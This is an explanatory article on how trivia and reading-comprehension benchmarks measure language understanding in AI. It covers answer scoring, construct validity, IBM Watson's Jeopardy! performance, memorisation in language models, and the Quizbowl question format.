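# Trivia Benchmarks, Reading-Comprehension Tests and the Measurement of Language Understanding in AI

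## What quiz questions and reading tests ask of a machine

Question answering is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers build such programs for practical use, and they also use questions to test them. They collect many questions with known answers, have a program answer them, and report the share it gets right. Such a collection, together with its scoring rules, is called a benchmark.

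A trivia benchmark consists of short factual questions, given without any text that contains the answers. A passage-based test consists of a text and questions about it, like a school reading exercise. High scores on either kind have served as evidence that a machine understands language. But a machine can answer correctly either by understanding the words in front of it or by recalling a fact it learned earlier, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

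Nearly all the machines that take these tests are now language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text by predicting missing or upcoming words. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, and in the process the parameters come to hold many facts. Stored knowledge means facts that a system holds before the test begins, either in its parameters or, in some older systems, in a database.

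### Three ways to put a question

In *Deep Read* (1999), Hirschman, Light and colleagues printed a children's news story about the Library of Congress, followed by five questions, as a sample of the school tests they wanted a program to take. The third question is "When did this library burn down?" A tester could ask a machine this question in three ways.

In the closed-book setting, the machine gets only the question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this "closed-book question answering" and compared the machine to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. In the search setting, the machine may look through a collection of documents or the web, as in an open-book exam, but nobody tells it where the answer is. In the passage setting, the tester gives it a text that contains the answer. Roberts and colleagues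 regard this as a simplified version of the open-book task, because someone else has already done the retrieval, which means finding a stored fact or a document that contains the answer.

| Step | Closed-book | With search | With a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Find the fact | In stored knowledge | By writing queries and choosing among documents | In the supplied text |
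| Read a text | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Combine facts | If the question joins several | If the question or the evidence has several parts | If the answer lies across sentences |
| Phrase the answer | In free wording | In free wording | In free wording, or by marking a stretch of the text |

Every column requires some language processing. To parse the library question, a machine has to work out what "this library" refers to and recognize that "when" calls for a date. Combining facts can matter even in a short question. To give the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, a machine has to identify John Lennon and then find that he was born in Liverpool.

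A model's score depends heavily on whether it is given a text containing the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used test of 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small language models on SQuAD questions, first with no text (closed-book) and then with a text containing the answer. Every model was much more accurate with the text. The larger models did better closed-book because they had memorised more of their training text. All the models did better with the original SQuAD paragraph than with a passage from their training data. *NanoKnow* compares the paragraph to an answer booklet and the passage to a textbook.

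The same models do not lead in every setting. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models in all three settings and in a fourth that uses images. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% closed-book but only 36.2% on the part that asks for long replies based on a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. With search the two were nearly level, at 74.8% and 73.2%. Subtracting one of a model's scores from another makes little sense, because the questions differ from part to part and the closed-book part keeps only those that five openly available models all got wrong. The reversal between the two models is harder to dismiss. Differences in how often they declined to answer explain little of it, because o3 still led by 58.2% to 35.5% when each model was scored only on the closed-book questions it attempted.

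### The Library of Congress story

The story is datelined "Washington, D.C., 1964" and comes from remedial reading material for American pupils in grades 3 to 6. It begins with a fire that destroyed the nation's biggest library 150 years earlier, during a war with the British. Book lovers began to rebuild it the next year, and Thomas Jefferson helped by giving 6,457 of his books. The last paragraph is about ancient libraries, where the books were clay tablets and the people who looked after them were called "men of the written tablets".

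The first question is "Who gave books to the new library?" A well-read American can answer "Jefferson" without reading the story, but a pupil who relies on the text has to see that "it" in the sentence about Jefferson's gift refers to the library.

The second question, the name of "our national library", is even easier to answer from memory. Answering it from the text takes a small inference, because the sentence that mentions a national library begins "From the start, it was", and the name that "it" refers to is in the previous sentence.

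Anyone who remembers when British troops burned Washington will date the fire to 1814. The story gives the date twice, once as a year and once as 150 years before 1964.

The fourth question, about the library's location, is odd for a reading test because memory is a more reliable source for the answer than the story. The story's only clue that the library is in Washington is the dateline.

Nearly everyone needs the story to answer the remaining question, "Why were some early people called 'men of the written tablets'?" The reader has to combine two neighbouring sentences, one about clay tablets serving as books and one about the people who took care of them. A specialist in the ancient Near East might already know the answer, though, and the question's wording gives a good guesser a hint.

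So four of the five questions are open to a person who has never seen the story. Supplying a passage does not by itself exclude memory, and for a language model the problem is worse than for a pupil of nine, since the model has read far more and may even have met this story, with its questions, in its training text. (Testers can check by removing the passage and asking anyway, a procedure known as a passage-free control.)

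What a machine remembers can also conflict with the text it is given. The Library of Congress' *Book(s) Burning* (2025) reports that Jefferson did not give his books away, but that Congress purchased all 6,487 of them. It also describes later fires in 1825 and 1851, the second of which burned about 35,000 of some 55,000 volumes. A machine that answered the first question with "nobody, Congress bought them" would be more historically accurate but get a lower mark. A sixth question, asking how many of Jefferson's books the library received, could help show where the machine got its answer, which the first four cannot do. An answer of 6,457 would suggest it used the story, while 6,487 would suggest it used knowledge from elsewhere.

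A question about a passage can also be designed to require outside facts. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question that asks for the population of a country Donald Trump visited, where the passage mentions the country but not its population. The machine must identify the country from the passage and get the population from elsewhere. They consider such questions undesirable in a reading test, although they also regard using background knowledge as a key part of reading and admit that the boundaries are fuzzy.

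### From answers to scores

The traditional way to score an answer is to compare its words with an answer key. Exact match gives one point if the answer is identical to the key and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the scoring rules Rajpurkar and colleagues set for SQuAD, both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the words in the answer that also occur in the key, and recall is the share of the words in the key that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

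F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the key to the second question is "Library of Congress" and the machine answers "the Library". Removing the article leaves one word, which is in the key, so precision is 1. The answer contains one of the key's three words, so recall is 1/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 1/3) / (4/3), or 0.5, and exact match is 0.

The result depends on conventions that have little to do with language ability. Hirschman and colleagues also dropped "of" and other common words before counting, which would leave two words in the key and raise recall to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67. Extra words also lower the score. If the key to the third question is "1814" and the machine replies "It burned in 1814", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4, lower than for the uninformative "the Library". People lose marks in the same way. Their F1 on SQuAD, calculated from how closely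 their answers matched one another, was 86.8%.

Exact-match marking can lower published scores substantially. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 closed-book answers that it had counted as wrong. In 20 cases the answer was right but phrased differently, in another 20 the answer key lacked a correct alternative, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. After correcting for these problems, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, up from about 35% under automatic marking.

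Many testers therefore use a second language model to compare the answer with the key, given the question. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared the marking methods on 1,288 answers to passage questions that two of the team had marked by hand. The correlation with the human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judging model. The judges did well on numbers and less well on answers such as job titles. Cheng and colleagues use model judges throughout. Better marking removes one source of error but doesn't show how the machine reached its answer.

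### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. A model that does well on an "intelligence" benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent. Without high construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, warns *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. Still, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

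*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) applies this idea to reading tests. It takes six aspects of construct validity from psychology and gives most weight to the "substantive" aspect, which is whether right answers come from the process the test is meant to exercise. A machine that answers "Washington" from memory fails on this aspect, even if it scores well. Another aspect is coverage. The answers to four of the five library questions are a name, a date or a place, so those questions cover little of what there is to understand in the story.

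Judging whether a test measures language understanding requires a definition of it, and there is no agreed one. Some writers, such as the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), define understanding an expression as pairing it with the correct meaning. Others mean building a model of the situation that the words describe. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019), such a model represents the objects involved, their properties and relations, and the results of their interactions. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, similarly expect a reader of stories to know where things are, when events happen, how one event causes another and why people act as they do.

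Psychologists have a scheme that covers both senses, and Sugawara and colleagues adapt it to machines. At the lowest level, a reader works out who did what in a single sentence, for instance that Jefferson gave books. At the next level, the reader links sentences, for instance by connecting "it" to the library. At the highest level, the reader builds a situation model, a connected picture of the whole. A reader who has pictured the fire and the restocking will conclude that a visitor in 1816 could not have consulted a copy that the Library owned in 1812, even though no sentence in the story covers this.

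Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, make a similar distinction within the human brain. They argue that the brain's language areas achieve only shallow understanding, based on knowledge of how people use words. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They hypothesize that deep understanding requires other areas that model minds, objects and places. They also grant that shallow understanding can be enough to answer questions and hold a simple conversation, which makes it hard to use question answering as proof of deep understanding.

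Gardner and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a practical rule that whoever can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. Because the questions must be arbitrary, five questions under a news story fall well short of this standard. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) instead argues that Bender and Koller's definition wrongly assumes understanding is a single thing.

Whether quizzes test understanding depends on how understanding is defined. If it means recovering what a sentence says, a one-line quiz question requires some of it, but such a question gives a machine very little from which to build a model of a situation. Some researchers hold that quizzes test language well enough, since a machine can hardly answer a question it has failed to parse. Others hold that passage-based tests are better, because the tester knows which text the machine was supposed to understand.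 A third group holds that neither kind, as usually built, tests language well enough, because a machine can get through both by memory or by word matching, which means choosing an answer because nearby words resemble the question.

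## The argument that quiz success is mostly stored facts

Critics of trivia benchmarks argue that a short factual question mainly tests whether a machine has the fact. They say the machine needs the question's wording only to look something up, which takes little understanding. The argument reached a wide audience in February 2011, when IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against the show's two most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. IBM also claims in that article that Watson, unlike a search engine, "can understand questions posed in natural language", but critics answered within days of the match that Watson was mostly a search engine.

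In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue written as a statement, such as "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", and a contestant responds "What is Argentina?" The first contestant to press a buzzer gets to respond, and a wrong response costs money. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, all the contestants bet on a single clue and have 30 seconds to write down a response.

### How Watson produced an answer

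*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published before the match, explains that IBM's engineers stocked Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works. Software then enlarged this collection by fetching related web pages, cutting them into short pieces and keeping the most informative ones. Watson had no access to the web during play, so every answer had to come from stored knowledge.

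Watson first analysed the clue, using several parsers for its grammar and other components to pick out names and work out what the pronouns referred to. It also looked for the word that indicates the type of answer. In a chess clue about "this maneuver", invented in the 1500s to speed up the game, that word is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The engineers found 2,500 different type words in a sample of 20,000 clues, and about 12% of the clues had none.

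Watson then searched for candidate answers by turning the clue into several queries and running them through more than one search engine, over whole documents, short passages and databases. It took candidates from the titles of matching documents and the names in matching passages, which produced several hundred per clue. Later stages could not recover a right answer that this search missed, and for about 15% of clues the right answer was not among the top 250 candidates. Looking up the answer directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues, because the clues involve too many kinds of relation, worded in too many ways.

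A quick filter then reduced the candidates to about 100. For each one, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 programs scored the passages it found. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words cannot separate Ford from Nixon, since both names are in the passage, and neither can one that looks for shared strings of words. A third scorer compares logical forms, which are diagrams of who did what to whom, and gives Nixon the higher score because he receives the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, one ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

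Finally, Watson merged candidates that named the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each one's scores into a confidence estimate. It learned from old clues with known answers how to weight the scores. In the ordinary rounds, it pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the top candidate was high enough. In tests on unseen clues, it got about 85% right when it answered only the 70% it was most confident about.

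Telling the pardoner from the pardoned in the Nixon example means working out who did what in a sentence, which is the lowest level of understanding that psychologists distinguish. Watson did some of this, but only to choose among candidate answers that a search had already found.

### How far searching alone gets

Much of the success came from search. Chu-Carroll and Fan, in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, report that 94.7% of *Jeopardy!* answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. One clue describes a country singer who went to prison for robbery and was pardoned by Ronald Reagan in 1972. Merle Haggard's article mentions all of this, so a search that finds the article can take the answer from its title.

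Chu-Carroll and Fan, who both worked on Watson, searched for the answers to 2,000 clues with Wikipedia as the only text. A search on each clue's important words returned 50 articles, and for 66.5% of the clues the answer was in one of the titles. Adding two kinds of passage search raised the figure to 81.4%. The system still had to pick the answer out of the results, and Watson's scorers ranked the right one first for 59.3% of the clues.

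The physicist Stephen Wolfram ran a cruder version of the experiment a few weeks before the broadcast. Wolfram (2011), in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, took a random sample of the roughly 200,000 clues that had aired, typed them into ordinary search engines and ignored any sites about the show itself. He counted how often the answer appeared anywhere in the titles and text snippets on the first page of results. The answer appeared for 69% of clues with Google, 68% with Ask and 63% with Bing, according to a Slashdot post by destinyland, *Google Would Beat Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*. The post compares these figures with the 60% that an average contestant gets right, but the search engines had an easier task, because a contestant has to give a single answer rather than a page of results that contains it.

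Wolfram knew this. When he took the title of the first result as the answer, the best search engines were right only about 20% of the time. The drop from 69% to 20% is a rough measure of how much work remains after the right page has turned up. Henry Lieberman, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, invites readers of *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011) to type the clues into Google to see how well Watson really did, but he adds that picking the answer out of the resulting pages "is no mean feat".

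IBM's earlier attempts support him. Before building Watson, the engineers spent four weeks adapting a question-answering system that had ranked among the best in government-run evaluations. They gave it a collection of texts that contained the answers to more than 90% of a sample of 500 clues. The system got 13% right. Some of the texts may have mentioned an answer without giving any reason to connect it with the clue, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The system had most of the facts it needed but usually could not work out which one answered the clue.

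Wolfram described IBM's approach as statistically matching questions to answers that somebody has already written down. He said his own company's product, Wolfram|Alpha, instead converts a question into a precise internal form and computes the answer from curated data. He wrote that Wolfram|Alpha "in a sense" fully understands every answer it gives, and that most of those answers are new.

Wolfram was promoting a competing product, and he uses "understands" to describe how it handles data more than how it handles questions. A commenter on his post had asked Wolfram|Alpha whether the Atlantic or the Pacific has the greater area. It dropped the first half of the question and returned a page of facts about both oceans. An employee of Wolfram's company conceded that it could have trouble with longer questions. So a machine can represent a fact exactly and still misinterpret a question about it.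 Watson was roughly the reverse, since it handled questions flexibly but did not represent facts reliably.

### What Watson got wrong

In a blog post on 17 February 2011, the day after the last episode, The New Atlantis (2011), a journal about technology and society, tried to infer Watson's abilities from its mistakes. The post lists Watson's wrong responses and some cases where it gave no response but the on-screen display showed a poor first choice. It sorts them into six overlapping groups.

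| What went wrong, according to the post | Example | Watson's first choice | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing the clue wanted | Entering a private place in order to listen in secret | Eavesdropper | Eavesdropping |
| Type of thing the category wanted | "Computer Keys": proverbially, where the heart is | Home Is Where the Heart Is | Home |
| Worldly logic | The decade of the first modern crossword and the Oreo | 1920s, just after Jennings had given that answer and been told it was wrong | 1910s |
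| Jokes and puns | A rapper worth more than his name implies | 50 Cent, with too little confidence to buzz | 50 Cent |
| No distinctive keywords | A short, clear manual that *The New Yorker* reviewed in 1959 | Dorothy Parker | *The Elements of Style* |
| Facts that must be combined in stages | A U.S. city and the names of its airports | Toronto | Chicago |

The post argues that most clues contain specific words closely associated with the answer, and that Watson almost always did well on those clues. Watson had trouble when such words were missing or when it had to combine several pieces of knowledge. The post concludes that "Watson really cannot process natural language in a very sophisticated way".

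This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the post collects failures without counting how many clues of each type Watson got right. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports that in one round Watson beat the humans to the buzzer and answered 24 of 30 clues. Some of those 24 presumably involved puns or lacked good keywords. Jennings, who had watched recordings of Watson's practice games, thought it could understand wordplay. He told Heussner (2011), in *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match*, that it "effortlessly handled" things he had believed computers could not do. He also said its errors were spectacular. For example, an IBM developer had told him that Watson once gave "cholesterol" as the Russian word for goodbye.

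Some of the mistakes have little to do with language. A reader pointed out beneath the post that Watson repeated the wrong decade because IBM had given it no way to detect what the other contestants said. In the 50 Cent example, Watson had the right answer but didn't give it because its confidence was too low.

Another error is harder to classify. A clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold in 1904. Watson answered "leg", when the right response was that he was missing one. (Jennings had already guessed wrongly that he was missing a hand.) David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, blamed the word "oddity". Lieberman explains that to know what is odd about a body, one has to know what is normal, and a sentence in a database does not show whether someone recorded it because it was typical or because it was strange. Watson had the fact about Eyser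 but lacked the everyday knowledge that having a leg is normal. That could count as a failure to understand a word or as a gap in stored knowledge, which the argument against trivia assumes are separate things.

The match measured reaction speed as well as knowledge and language. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) complained about the advantage the buzzer gave Watson, because nobody needs another demonstration that computers react faster than people. He thought Watson would still have done very well if the contestants had taken turns, but that the result would have been much closer. The winning margin is therefore a poor guide to Watson's knowledge or language ability, and the tests on old clues, which left out the buzzer, are better evidence.

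### Chicago and Toronto

Watson's best-known error came in Final Jeopardy on the second night. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose "largest airport is named for a World War II hero" and whose second largest is named for a battle from that war. Jennings and Rutter both wrote "Chicago". Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

A person can solve this clue by thinking of American cities with at least two airports and checking the airports' names. Chicago has O'Hare, named after the naval pilot Edward O'Hare, and Midway, which shares its name with the battle of 1942. Each step is easy, but no single step gives the answer. Searching for the words in the clue doesn't help, because a great many documents mention airports, heroes and the Second World War, and few of them are about Chicago.

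IBM's engineers knew that clues like this were a problem. *Fact based question decomposition in DeepQA*, by Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues, explains that Final Jeopardy clues often describe very different aspects of the answer, so a search that uses all of them at once returns mostly irrelevant results. The solution is to split the clue into parts, answer each separately and combine the results. For this clue, that would mean listing the cities with an airport named after a war hero and those with an airport named after a battle, then finding a city on both lists. Watson had a component for splitting clues but still got this one wrong.

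According to Rashid, Ferrucci explained after the game that category names on *Jeopardy!* "only weakly suggest" what kind of answer is wanted, so Watson gave them little weight. If the words "U.S. city" had been in the clue itself, Watson would have given more weight to American cities. He added that there are several Torontos in the United States, and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League.

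The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* gives a fuller version, heard from people on the IBM project. At first the engineers had Watson discard answers that did not fit the category. So many categories were jokes or tortured puns that Watson got more answers right without this filter, so they turned it off, but they overlooked that Final Jeopardy categories are never jokes.

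This makes the mistake look less stupid. Ignoring the category was a good policy on average, but it failed on a clue where any regular viewer would have taken the category literally. The policy explains why Watson didn't rule out Toronto, but not why it failed to put Chicago first from the airport names, the part of the clue that required combining facts. Toronto's main airport is named after a prime minister, and its island airport after a First World War pilot.

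Watson did at least give Toronto a low confidence score, though accounts differ on the figure. Rashid and Heussner both put it at about 30%, while Mind Matters (2019), quoting Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about Watson, gives 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Watson also bet only $947. With confidence that low, it probably would not have buzzed in during an ordinary round.

In *Explaining Watson*, Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) offered a judgement that fits the evidence better than IBM's or the critics'. They argue that Watson "almost completely abandons the standard view of semantics", in which a program works out the meaning of a sentence and then acts on it. They also point out that Watson used nearly every technique that computational linguists had developed, including parsing and logical forms, but used them to score candidate answers. They add that nobody could explain why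 Watson worked, even though IBM had published how it did.

### From documents to parameters

Watson's engineers could trace an answer to a sentence in its documents, but a language model has only its parameters to draw on. If quiz success comes mostly from stored facts, a model's scores should depend on which facts appeared in its training data. Researchers tested this in several ways between 2020 and 2023.

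Much of that work used TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2017. It contains about 95,000 questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote for trivia websites, along with evidence documents that the researchers gathered afterwards. It began as a reading test, but without the documents it is a trivia benchmark, and Roberts and colleagues used it that way in their closed-book experiments of 2020.

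The researchers took T5, a family of language models from Google, and trained each model further on pairs of questions and answers. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, answered 29.1% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly, and the largest, with 11 billion, answered 50.1%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of stored facts, because a larger model may also be better at parsing questions. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the largest model extra practice in filling in names and dates, the kind of facts that trivia questions ask for, which they had removed from Wikipedia sentences. Its score rose to 60.5%.

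Some of the facts came from the question sets. A benchmark usually has a training part, from which a model learns how to answer, and a test part, which determines the score. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) checked how much the two parts overlapped in TriviaQA, in Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and in WebQuestions, which draws on Google's suggested searches. A program compared the answers, and people checked 1,000 test questions from each set for close paraphrases in the training part.

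| Question set | Test answers that also occur as training answers | Test questions with a close paraphrase in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

On Natural Questions, the biggest T5 model correctly answered 77.2% of the questions that had a paraphrase in the training set, but only 9.4% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. BART, a smaller language model, scored 67.6% and 0.8% on the same two groups. A program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer did slightly better overall than BART.

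These results are among the best evidence for the argument because the familiar and unfamiliar questions used much the same language. People type questions into Google in similar English whether or not a training set contains a similar question, so a model that can parse one kind can presumably parse the other. Systems that could look up documents did far better on the unfamiliar questions, which suggests that the questions were answerable and that the closed-book models lacked the facts. Still, recognizing that two differently worded questions mean the same thing is a language skill, if a modest one. The experiment also covers only the question sets, not what the models had learned from the far larger body of text on which they first trained.

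In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's main subject and its answer. For a question about a poet's birthplace, they counted documents that named both the poet and the town. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the documents. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% right when there were around 10,000.

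The researchers found no sign that questions about obscure things are harder to understand, which could also have explained the correlation. People who answered with the relevant Wikipedia article in front of them were, if anything, more accurate on the rare facts. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed the relevant documents for certain questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many such documents. The wording of the questions had not changed, so the missing facts must have caused the drop.

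### Tests that set out to measure recall

The best-known recent trivia benchmarks are not presented as tests of language understanding. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short questions that each have one indisputable answer. It chose questions that its own models of the time tended to get wrong, and GPT-4o, then its standard model, answered 38.2% correctly. OpenAI describes the benchmark as a measure of factual accuracy and of whether models can distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they cannot. It also cautions that the benchmark covers only short questions of this kind.

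In 2025 researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions. They removed duplicates and wrong answer keys and evened out the topics. They subtitled it a benchmark "to Measure Parametric Knowledge", meaning the facts in a model's parameters. The closed-book part of the FACTS tests by Cheng and colleagues has the same purpose.

Scores on SimpleQA Verified show how far recall can vary between otherwise comparable systems. In November 2025 Google reported 72.1% for its Gemini 3 Pro, 34.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three were leading models that could write essays and computer programs, follow long instructions and hold conversations. Differences in stored facts, and in how readily each model answers when unsure, are a much more plausible explanation for the gap than one model understanding English more than twice as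 well as another.

### The argument step by step

Put as a series of premises, the case against trivia benchmarks runs as follows.

1. To answer a trivia question, a machine needs to have the relevant fact in store.
2. Differences in stored facts cause large differences in scores, even when the difficulty of the language stays the same.
3. Getting from the wording of the question to the stored fact takes little understanding of language.
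4. Therefore a high score is mainly evidence of stored facts and only weak evidence of understanding.

The first premise is true except for lucky guesses and questions whose wording reveals the answer. Research on overlapping questions and on the frequency of facts strongly supports the second, and Kandpal and colleagues come close to proving it for one model by removing training documents.

The third premise is the weak one. IBM's earlier system got 13% even though most of the answers were in its texts, and Watson needed parsers, logical forms and dozens of scorers to do well. The premise looks convincing if one considers only how often a search engine finds a page with the answer on it. For language models the evidence is mostly indirect. The experiments show that a model fails when it lacks the fact, but leave open how it succeeds when it has the fact. It might analyse the question fully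 or loosely associate a few words.

A little arithmetic makes clear what a score can establish. Let *k* be the share of questions for which the machine has the fact, and *u* the share of those for which it gets from the wording to the fact. If guesses are ignored, the score *s* is

s = k × u

Since neither share can exceed 1, the score cannot be higher than either of them. A model that scores 72% must therefore get from the question to a fact it has at least 72% of the time. A score of 30% is much less informative, because the model might have every fact but fail to get to it from most of the questions, or it might always get to the facts it has but have only 30% of them.

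The formula also suggests that the same kind of quiz can measure different things at different times. For IBM's earlier system, *k* was high, perhaps 0.9, so *u* must have been around 0.14, and progress on *Jeopardy!* clues depended largely on better processing of language and evidence. Today's leading models seldom misread a one-line question, so *u* is close to 1 and most of the difference between their scores comes from *k*. The argument against trivia benchmarks is therefore stronger for current models than it was for Watson.

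The stored-facts argument does not show that language processing is absent. A machine that always answers "Nixon" when asked whom Ford pardoned, and "Ford" when asked who pardoned Nixon, is distinguishing the two questions somehow. How much language processing this takes depends on how the questions are written, and a writer can make such distinctions much more demanding.

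## The defence of quizzes as tests of language

Defenders of trivia benchmarks say that much depends on who writes the questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, point out that a benchmark works much like a quiz tournament, in which somebody writes questions, contestants answer them, and the organisers rank the contestants. Tournament organisers have spent decades learning to make that ranking fair, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger think AI researchers have ignored what they learned. They hold that good trivia involves connecting facts as well as collecting them, and that computers need this skill too. But they don't want researchers to hand everything over to quiz enthusiasts, who they think know little about which questions challenge computers.

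### What quiz writers do differently

Quiz writers work hard to remove ambiguity. One whose clue mentioned that the television doctor Gregory House lives at number 221B added at once that he is not Sherlock Holmes. Natural Questions, by contrast, is a set of real Google queries, one of which is what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. Its answer key accepts 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport, so a system gets the mark only if it happens to assume that the question is about men's ice hockey.

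They also decide in advance which answers to accept. On a question about potential energy, for example, the moderator must accept "gravitational potential energy", ask for more detail if a player says "energy", and reject "potential". Experts rule on any remaining dispute without knowing which team is which. Benchmarks usually lack such procedures. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger looked at 100 SQuAD questions on which one leading system had outscored another, and judged about two thirds of these wins spurious, mostly because the two answers were equally good.

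### A Quizbowl question, clue by clue

They recommend the format of Quizbowl, a contest between teams from American schools and universities. A moderator reads several sentences that all describe the same answer, and a player who recognises it can interrupt at any point. A team that answers wrongly loses points, and the other team gets to hear the rest of the question. Writers order the clues from hardest to easiest, which they call pyramidal, so an earlier correct answer shows more skill. Reaction speed matters more on *Jeopardy!* because its buzzers work only after the host has finished reading.

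*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the format's demands with a question about an opera. The question's first sentence describes the librettist, who at the premiere played a character whose dying wish is for a glass of wine. The question names neither man. A player has to work out that the librettist is Emanuel Schikaneder and the character is Papageno, and then infer the opera from the two names.

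In the second sentence, somebody tells "that character" to ring bells to summon his love. A player learns a new fact about Papageno from this only by connecting "that character" with the previous sentence.

In the third, a man who claims to have killed a serpent has his mouth padlocked for lying. In the opera this is Papageno again, but "a man" sounds like somebody new, and Rodriguez and colleagues take him to be Tamino, the hero. Their mistake shows how hard such references can be, even for the researchers who chose the question.

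The fourth sentence finally gives some names, though it misspells Sarastro's and that of the woman Tamino must undergo tests to rescue from him. Anyone who knows the plot can answer at this point. The last sentence describes the answer as a Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". A player who knows only a little about Mozart can now answer *The Magic Flute*, but still has to translate "enchanted" into "magic" and "woodwind instrument" into "flute".

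Rodriguez and colleagues collected 119,247 questions of this kind, containing more than 650,000 sentences. They also have 3.9 million records of people playing online, which show when each player interrupted and whether the answer was right. An average player interrupts after hearing about 65% of a question and is right about 60% of the time. These records give a much better picture of human ability than a single accuracy figure from paid online workers. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues concede that Quizbowl does not explicitly probe particular features of language, and say that it "uses language to ask what humans know".

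### How many questions a fair ranking needs

A question that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, does not help a tester identify the better system. A question with a faulty answer key may even favour the worse one. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call the share of questions free of these problems the effective dataset proportion, written ρ. They illustrate it with two imaginary datasets, each with wrong keys for 16% of its questions. In the better dataset, most questions are challenging but answerable. The worse one has more trivial or impossible questions, and its errors fall on the few that would have separated the systems, so its ρ is only 0.16.

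They then simulated contests between two systems, A and B, whose chances of answering a useful question correctly are *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>. If a test has *N* questions, only ρ*N* of them count, and the number that each system gets right follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

R<sub>A</sub> ~ Binomial(ρN, a<sub>A</sub>)  and  R<sub>B</sub> ~ Binomial(ρN, a<sub>B</sub>)

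They used 5,000 simulated contests to find the smallest test on which the better system came out ahead 95% of the time. About 2,500 questions were enough if all of them discriminated between the systems. If only a quarter did, the test needed about 15,000.

These numbers depend on how far apart the two systems are. A standard approximation, in which *a* is their average accuracy, is

ρN ≈ 1.645² × 2a(1 − a) / (a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>)²

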